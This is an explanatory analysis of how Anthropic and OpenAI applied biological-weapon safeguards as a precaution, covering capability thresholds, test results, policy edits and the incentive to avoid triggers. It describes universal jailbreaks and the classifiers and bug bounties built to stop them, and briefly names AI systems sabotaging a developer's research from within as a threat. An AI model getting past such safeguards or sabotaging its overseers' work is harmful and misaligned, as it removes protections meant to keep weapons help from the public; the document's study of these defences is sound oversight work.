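# Why frontier AI developers sometimes activate safeguards as a precaution instead of avoiding the trigger

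## Capability triggers and the incentive to avoid them

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety policies that promise stronger safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. The company must put these safeguards in place before release, and in some cases before any further development. The company itself judges whether the model has the ability, and because the safeguards cost money and can delay a launch, it has a reason to conclude that the model does not. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have several times activated such safeguards without establishing that the model had reached the dangerous level, a step that may be called precautionary activation.

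### If-then commitments

Policy researchers call a promise of this form an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development until they are. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that the developer names in advance. Evaluations test how close a model is to that threshold, and the trigger is a finding that requires the developer to apply the stronger safeguards.

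In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model crosses this threshold, its developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. The developer must also store the model where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even keep the model.

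The threshold is harder to test than its definition suggests, because nobody can run the ideal experiment. It would give novices a laboratory, some money, the model and an instruction to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Developers instead use slow and expensive laboratory trials with harmless organisms, or quick sets of questions on chemistry and biology. The quick tests are easier than the real task, so a low score is decent evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has reached it.

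Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, sets a threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The model then needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which cover both misuse by customers and theft of the weights by non-state attackers. If these are not ready, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking the model's answers in one field. If it cannot do that, it must withdraw the model or, where security is the problem, delete the weights.

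OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then meet a High standard of security and put safeguards against misuse in place before outside release. Critical covers, among other things, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The 2025 text has no finished set of safeguards for that level and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some. This is a blocking requirement, because declaring that a model has reached Critical would stop work on it.

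The wider field has copied the pattern unevenly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which warned that voluntary commitments would not contain the risks adequately. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies. Nine of them name capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

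### The avoidance argument

The case for suspicion runs through four facts about who does what.

1. The developer writes the threshold. Law has not changed this much. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, obliges large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and leaves the definitions to them.
2. The developer runs the tests, choosing the tasks, the effort and the date.
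3. The developer reads the result. At Anthropic, under version 2.2, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the ultimate determination. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members, can decide without it, and has the final word, subject to reversal by the board.
4. The developer pays for the safeguards. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard alone to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it.

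A developer that finds its model below a capability threshold avoids the expense of safeguards, any delay, and any business lost because the safeguards annoy customers. This incentive can affect the finding even if nobody lies, because a test may go unrepeated or a tired committee may read an ambiguous score generously. Karnofsky has since described this kind of pressure around Anthropic's higher thresholds.

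A policy known in advance gives a company reason to build safeguards early. This weakens the argument in one respect, because it treats the burden of safeguards as fixed at the moment of decision. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, described the original as an internal "forcing function" and credited it with the development of better classifiers, the separate models that screen inputs and outputs for dangerous content. OpenAI likewise commits to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A company that has done this work faces a much smaller burden when the trigger comes. The size of the reduction depends on the safeguard, and early work can't reduce the burden of a blocking requirement.

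### Where avoidance could enter

Threshold avoidance means choosing tests, interpretations, definitions or timing so that a trigger is never declared. Published documents contain examples of opportunities to do each of these, but none of the examples establishes that a developer intended to avoid a trigger.

An evaluation shows only what testers draw out of a model, a process known as elicitation. Better prompts, added software tools and further training all raise scores, so a developer that wants a low score can stop early. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) records that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in steps before answering. The company thought the risk of substantially underestimating capabilities was low.

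The way thresholds are defined can also leave developers room to avoid them. Uplift, the improvement that a model makes to a person's chance of completing a harmful task, depends on what the person would otherwise have used. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline makes avoidance harder, because a baseline that moved with the market would make each new model look like a small addition to the last. A change by Anthropic in April 2026 had the opposite effect. Its threshold for automated AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose doubled progress, which is probably harder to reach because, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, points out, doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic called the change a clarification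 with no significant effect on substance, and that may well be right.

Timing matters because a developer can release a model, or use it widely inside the company, before anyone tests it thoroughly. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had improved the elicitation, and then lengthened the interval to six months. The longer interval is more serious than the trivial three-day delay, although the policy also called for comprehensive testing whenever a model improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in training compute.

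Finally, a developer can remove a trigger by rewriting the policy. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion. Version 2 dropped the category on the ground that persuasion did not fit the framework's idea of severe harm, which it defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". Rewriting can also be the candid choice. Anthropic stated in 2026 that it could have defined its next two safety levels in a way that made compliance easy, but chose to restructure the policy openly instead. The research group GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, judges it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow.

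Weakening the safeguards that a threshold requires is easy to confuse with avoiding the threshold. In May 2025, the month in which it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to stop. The earlier wording explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change made the standard easier to meet but left the threshold where it was, and if anything reduced the temptation to deny that a model had crossed it. OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without similar protections, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

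### Rule-out and rule-in standards

Evaluations are often inconclusive, so it matters what a policy requires when they are. A rule-out standard requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability, while a rule-in standard requires them only once the developer has shown that the model has it. Both lead to the same decision when a model is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, but in the cases between, only the rule-out standard requires safeguards. It will therefore catch more of the dangerous models but also burden more of the harmless ones, a version of the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms that METR raised in 2023.

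The middle ground between clearly low and clearly high risk has turned out to be large. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that risks were low, but the tests did not show that risks were high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

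Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly set a rule-out standard. To stay at the lower level of protection, the company had to provide an account of the likely threats, strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills, proof that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not elicit them, and a forecast of how far test results might improve before the next round. If it could not, Anthropic committed to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, Anthropic anticipates a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it still cannot exclude the risk.

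Anthropic was therefore complying with its policy when it applied ASL-3 to a model because it could not rule out CBRN-3. The voluntary act was its earlier decision to write the clause that required this. The compliance still has some value as evidence, because the two executives who judged whether CBRN-3 had been ruled out could have read the test evidence leniently. A rule-out standard does not remove that discretion. Anthropic acknowledged this in February 2026 about a threshold for automated AI research, where ruling the capability out had come to need more subjective assessments than it would like.

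OpenAI's framework contains no equivalent clause for the High level. The Safety Advisory Group can determine that a model has crossed the threshold, determine that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive", meaning further research such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards, but not to apply them while the research is unfinished. It comes closer to precaution only for Critical, where it requires additional protections during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. So when OpenAI treats a model as High before determining whether it has crossed the threshold, it does more than its framework requires, and the choice needs another explanation. OpenAI has still used rule-out language in practice. *Responding to the next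 frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in its model Astra, 25 days before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared the threshold met.

Another weakness is that safeguard requirements can be vague. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the framework's sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". If a company also decides how much protection is enough, it can declare that a trigger has been met without taking on much of a burden.

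Anthropic replaced its scheme in February 2026. It still plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons. But the nearest successor to the old rule-out clause is now a recommendation that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

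### What an activation is evidence of

Activating safeguards as a precaution is evidence against the argument that developers avoid triggers only to the extent that the developer could have avoided the trigger and would have benefited from doing so. The evidence is strongest when the developer could have defended a finding that the model had not reached the trigger, no clause required it to act when in doubt, and the safeguards were a noticeable burden. If the developer already used the safeguards on an earlier model, the activation is little evidence of how it would behave if a trigger meant halting development. Independent testers could provide better evidence by reproducing a negative finding with access to the unrestricted model, as could a developer by publishing its pass marks before it runs the tests.

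The absence of scandal is poor evidence that developers do not avoid triggers, because quiet avoidance leaves no public record. A developer that makes little effort to draw out a model's capabilities gets a low score and publishes a system card (the document on tests and safeguards that accompanies a model) placing the model below the threshold, just as an honest developer with a weak model would. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that Anthropic's 2024 tests were missing some techniques if the company had not reported it. The known activations therefore cannot show how often developers resist the temptation to avoid a trigger, because nobody can count the times they gave in. Activating safeguards for one model also does not show whether its predecessor, released without them, had already crossed the threshold.

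A developer's motives are even harder to establish. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a list by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of safety decisions that lost the company money or goodwill, including aggressive filtering of biological content. Amodei remarked that one could suggest ulterior motives for every item. Mowshowitz thinks other considerations compelled the company to make several of these decisions, partly in ways not obvious to the public, though he does not believe in schemes. The same activation can have several causes, each sufficient on its own, and a company explaining its decision will tend to emphasize the most creditable one.

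Apart from the wording of the policies, six explanations are in play:

- Activation may be cheap at the margin, because the safeguards touch only a narrow class of requests.
- The developer may already have paid for the safeguards, in anticipation of this model or for an earlier one.
- Settling whether the model has crossed may cost more, in money or in months, than protecting it.
- Caution may improve the developer's standing with customers, staff, governments or rivals.
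- Regulation may make an undeclared threshold riskier for the company than a declared one.
- The people deciding may believe that the model could contribute to a catastrophe, and want to prevent it.

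## Anthropic's provisional ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Every earlier Anthropic model was released under ASL-2, a baseline that includes training models to refuse dangerous requests and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. The company called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might later reverse the decision.

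### A decision taken before the results

Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model it launched before Opus 4, under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. That threshold concerns whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers compare what such people could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. The imagined attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist expertise.

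Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed some improvement on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold soon. After the launch, the company decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company acted early because it wanted to have the protections ready before its policy might require them. It also expected to revise them repeatedly and wanted to start that process sooner.

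Anthropic chose the safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would score. By the time its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer read the test results, the company had built the classifiers and paid outside hackers to attack them. A lenient reading of the results would have saved only the cost of running the safeguards, so the decision to activate them is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if Anthropic had not yet spent the money to develop them.

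Anthropic's early decision to apply ASL-3 was optional, but inconclusive tests later made it compulsory under the rule-out clause in the company's policy. This sequence explains why the launch announcement says the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", as if ASL-3 were optional, but also mentions the rule-out clause.

### The test evidence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers both Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because of evidence about biological risks. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI safety institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose results it does not publish.

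The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a trial of weapons planning. Anthropic hired participants through two outside firms and gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a version of Claude that had no safeguards and came with extended reasoning and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

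In its threat analysis, Anthropic set two thresholds for the uplift ratio, which is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. A ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%, which gives ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of 1.53 under the same updated rubric. All participants, with or without Claude, made critical errors in their plans.

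Opus 4's result thus fell below the level that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic still found it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". A company bent on avoiding the trigger would have used the published threshold to justify ruling out ASL-3.

The ratio was imprecise, though. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points for both the Opus 4 average and the control average, so if the two errors ran in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial could help clear the model or fail to clear it, but it could not easily have shown that the model was dangerous. With the control group at 25%, even flawless plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, below the 5 that marked significant additional risk. Anthropic would also have counted a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as significant, but if that means the difference between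 the two scores, it was impossible to reach too.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning the models about weapons development, testing both the ordinary versions and versions without the training to refuse. Anthropic asked for a judgment on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm, and set no pass mark. For Opus 4, the experts noted substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but found that the model still made errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Several outside testing partners told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had previously tested.

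The remaining tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Level that Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons-planning trial | Ratio up to 2.8 acceptable; 5 or more a significant additional risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 (score over five attempts) | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 (score over five attempts) | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
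| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on weapons knowledge | Beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching human level |
| Designing DNA that passes commercial screening | A complete working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

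The virology tasks are the strongest items on the list. Anthropic developed them with three outside organisations to test whether a model using software tools could complete a long process of acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. On one task, Opus 4 passed the level Anthropic had set for ruling the capability in. The questions with images did not help with the decision because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the experts on them. On weapons knowledge, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

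Anthropic neither argued for staying at ASL-2 nor declared the threshold crossed, though it could have emphasized the table's planning trial and knowledge questions to do the former, or its first virology task to do the latter. Its method of compiling the scores made a lenient assessment less likely. Versions of the model from different stages of training had different strengths, so the company gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any version, not just those of the model it meant to release.

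Senior staff also expressed concern about harm more bluntly than the system card did. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that chief scientist Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that a user could try to synthesize something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) placed the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledged that the company's staff disagreed about the size of the risk. Both statements are compatible with a sincere worry about catastrophe. Someone could have that worry without believing that the model had probably crossed the threshold, if they thought that being wrong would do great harm.

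### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 protections. Deloitte's experts found that it performed about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly worse than Opus 4. Its uplift ratio in the planning trial was only slightly higher than 3.7 Sonnet's, and it gained less on the virology tasks. Anthropic concluded from these results that Sonnet 4 had not improved enough to need ASL-3.

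That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the system card suggests. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, a range that called for additional evaluation under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic justified tolerating the scores by noting that Sonnet 4 remained below the *rule-in* threshold, but a rule-out standard uses the lower threshold, which Sonnet 4 exceeded on both tasks. The planning trial also had a weakness, because participants used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

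The avoidance argument applies better here than to any other part of the May 2025 launch. The safeguards existed, the results were mixed, and two executives had the discretion to call them good enough. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the executives a fair defence, since a model only slightly more capable than one already on the market adds little risk, as long as the judgment about the earlier model was sound. But a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could pass this kind of comparison all the way up to the threshold.

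The split between the two models is also evidence against the idea that Anthropic activates ASL-3 whenever the burden is small. If the classifiers had used no computing power and blocked no customers, the company could have applied them to both models and avoided the argument. In September 2025, Anthropic was still applying them only to the Opus 4 family.

### What the company switched on

The ASL-3 protections against misuse by customers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's refusals and other defences. Anthropic's biosecurity advisers thought a model would help a weapon-maker mostly through long and repeated interactions, so the company concentrated on techniques that unlock a whole subject. It did not try to stop someone from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

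Classifier guards are the first line of defence. They screen Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic wrote rules that sort uses into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but related to the threat, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. When the company re-ran the biology prompts from its ordinary safety tests with the guards in place, they blocked all the harmful responses.

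Anthropic activated the protections for "CBRN weapons," but at launch these guards, the most important new safeguard, covered only biological weapons, one of the four types. Anthropic disclosed this in a footnote and said it was considering extending them to some of the other CBRN threats. In its shorter public announcement, it referred to CBRN throughout and did not mention the limit. The narrow scope reflects the company's view that a pandemic would be the worst outcome, and it avoided false alarms for chemists and nuclear engineers.

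Anthropic supplemented the guards with slower, more powerful classifiers that examine conversations afterwards. These cannot interrupt an answer, but they can find jailbreaks that the guards missed and measure how often the guards block innocent users. A bug bounty pays researchers who find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic ran the first round before the launch, with the new classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it knows how to fix. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and planned to patch any they found within days or weeks.

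Legitimate researchers sometimes need answers that the safeguards block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from certain classifiers once it has checked that the organisation is genuine, has basic security and has a record of following the rules. It keeps monitoring exempt users and can turn the classifiers back on.

To protect the model weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls, most of them already common at other security-conscious firms. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, this limit means a thief would need a long time to steal them and would be more likely to be caught. Anthropic described the limit as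 preliminary and expected to tighten it over time.

Anthropic also promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. This option made the decision easier, because a company has less reason to wait for proof before taking a burdensome step if it can undo that step later.

### The policy edits before the launch

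Critics quickly noticed that Anthropic had amended its policy on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the security standard covers. It defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the protections but objected that the company had quietly weakened the requirements a week before the announcement.

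Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. In the scenarios behind CBRN-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to cause this. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so protecting against them would not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applies at a threshold for automated AI research, but there the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from within, which does not depend on theft.

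The argument about jailbreaks has some force, but it fits poorly with the rest of the standard. In its account of the activation, Anthropic explained that stolen weights would let an attacker run the model outside its monitoring, with the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat scenarios depend on. A thief who posted the weights online would give everyone that access. The argument about numbers depends on how many employees can request access to the relevant systems, which the policy does not state.

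The edit probably changed what Anthropic promised more than what it did. The two-person rule for access to the weights still restrains the employees whom the new wording excludes, and the company said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The edit removed the need to show that those defences were good enough. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have shown this under the old wording. If it could not, it would have had to fall back on the policy's interim measures.

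The other disputed edit concerned ASL-4, the next set of protections. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On launch day, Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, pointed out that the current policy contained no such public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. The company later added that its policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to the threshold, and that these were still missing.

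The changelog also records that on 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. By then the policy contained a CBRN-4 threshold, which a model reaches if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. Anthropic had not yet specified the protections such a model would need, and planned to add more information later.

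Under the old promise, declaring that a model needed ASL-3 would have obliged Anthropic to finish a difficult piece of work on ASL-4 before the launch, which would have given the company a strong reason to find that the model did not need ASL-3. Dropping the promise removed that reason. A reader of Obsolete's article on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether a provisional activation had technically left the promise unbroken. Anthropic did not use this defence, but acting "as if" a model had crossed a threshold is convenient, because the company gets credit for the safeguards without conceding the finding on which its other promises depend. Obsolete's author came to regard the change on insiders as the more significant retreat.

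Anthropic may therefore have loosened the safeguard requirements instead of avoiding the trigger. The timing is consistent with this. In October 2024, Anthropic had also replaced its list of specific ASL-3 measures with broad outcomes, which left it to judge its own compliance against a looser text. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or something close to it, just inside the expected range of 5–10%. Anthropic appears to have adjusted the standard until it could meet it on launch day.

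This reading has limits. Neither of the 2025 edits changed the requirements for preventing misuse, which matter most if jailbreaks are the main danger, and Anthropic met those requirements with new and fairly expensive technology. It published reasons for both edits, some of them good. Any company that wrote detailed security rules in 2023 for a model it would build in 2025 would probably need to revise them. Still, a company that changes its rules a week before it must meet them invites suspicion that the deadline drove the change. Anthropic could have reduced that suspicion by publishing an assessment of its security under both the old and new wording.

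### Why the provisional status lasted

To decide whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3, Anthropic needed to know whether the model helps untrained people do laboratory work, not just write plans. Some biologists think amateurs fail because they lack tacit knowledge, practical skill that manuals don't convey, such as recognising by eye when a reaction has finished. If they are right, a model could help people score higher on written plans without bringing them much closer to a weapon.

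In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. But all the participants did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many had supposed. The trial was too small and its tasks too easy to settle either question.

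The company then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. The study compares non-experts attempting real laboratory tasks with AI to a control group attempting them without it. The control group's performance shows how far a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, and the difference between the groups measures uplift. A larger sample would make the comparison much more reliable than the pilot's.

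In February 2026, Anthropic called the results of a laboratory trial ambiguous but did not name the trial or give any figures. The same month, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) presented what it calls the largest public randomized trial of how language models affect novices' performance in this kind of biology. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer or had covered only short tasks. The researchers registered the new trial's design in advance, fixed their statistical analysis before they learned which participants had used AI, and had independent judges assess the results. These precautions make it hard to bias the results in a sponsor's favor, but they don't address the delay between the release of the models tested, which date from mid-2025, and the paper's publication in 2026.

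By that time, the question about Opus 4 had lost most of its practical importance. Anthropic had released an updated model, Opus 4.1, in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card Addendum* shows that the main biological tests were designed to rule out ASL-4, with a set of additional automated tests for ASL-3. Determining whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold required months of expensive laboratory work, and Anthropic would have gained little from either answer. A finding that it had crossed the threshold would have changed nothing because the protections were already on, while a finding that it was safe at ASL-2 would have let Anthropic remove the classifiers from an ageing model but not from its more capable successors.

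Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 as a reversible measure, but it never announced a return to ASL-2 or a finding that the model had reached CBRN-3. It had found ASL-3 feasible at what it called reasonable cost, and its 2026 policy kept the protections even though no one had shown that they were needed. GovAI reads this commitment as holding whatever competitors do.

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but the unanswered question left it with a weaker case. A precautionary activation shows only that a company could not rule out a danger, which is much weaker evidence to bring to a legislator than proof that the danger exists. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic admitted that its internal uncertainty had translated into "a weak external case for taking multilateral action across the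 AI industry".

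## OpenAI's High biological designation and its open-weight models

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and draw on a user's own files, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, as the High threshold requires, and the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the decision as precautionary. OpenAI made the same choice on 7 August for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. Two days earlier, it had published two models whose weights anyone can download, after finding that they did not reach High. The High label meant extra filters and account checks for the products that OpenAI runs on its own servers, but it would probably have prevented the release of the downloadable models.

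### Warnings before the launch

A month before applying the High designation, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. It acknowledged that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon, but thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach the level. OpenAI had released o3, a reasoning model, that April without the designation.

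When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it said its models from that spring had already been "on the cusp" of the High designation.

OpenAI also disclosed in the June post that it had put early versions of its biological safeguards on o3 and other models below the threshold. The company used this period to improve its automated filters and fix problems in its human review. Heidecke told Axios that the finished system would need "near perfection", because even one failure in 100,000 would be too many.

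### How the new models compared with o3

OpenAI justified the July decision by arguing that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor on its own, could together carry a model across the threshold. Anthropic had reasoned the other way two months earlier, when it kept Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level of protection because the model was only slightly more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI's argument is the safer of the two, but if small improvements can add up to crossing the threshold, o3 may already have been past it.

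The test results do little to dispel that suspicion. OpenAI treats biology as the indicator for the whole category, because biological threats could do more harm than chemical ones. It ran four main sets of questions:

- On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, ChatGPT agent and o3 with web browsing both scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI's approximate baseline for human experts is 20%.
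- On virology questions with images, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None reached 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers.
- On finding errors in published laboratory protocols, a test called ProtocolQA, ChatGPT agent scored highest but stayed below the median expert's 42%.

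ProtocolQA was the main test on which the models still trailed the experts. OpenAI first reported a score of 43% for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. It later lowered the figure after further work to remove cases in which a model might have found the answer online.

Outside testers saw more of a difference. Eight members of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found ChatGPT agent roughly equal to o3 on most tasks but better at finding and combining several sources. On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer model. On a set of difficult virology questions chosen in a similar way, ChatGPT agent failed, as o3 had.

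Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had not been trained to refuse requests. They judged its knowledge close to a specialist's and thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. Novices would still need laboratory skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. This is mixed evidence about novices, the group the threshold concerns.

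The case for designating gpt-5-thinking as High was weaker still. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again places the model on the cusp of High, but explains that OpenAI applied the label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". SecureBio tested the model on five sets of biology questions, both in its ordinary form and without refusal training, and the results barely differed from o3's.

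| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking without refusals | o3 without refusals | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | – | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | – |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
| Very hard biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% | – |

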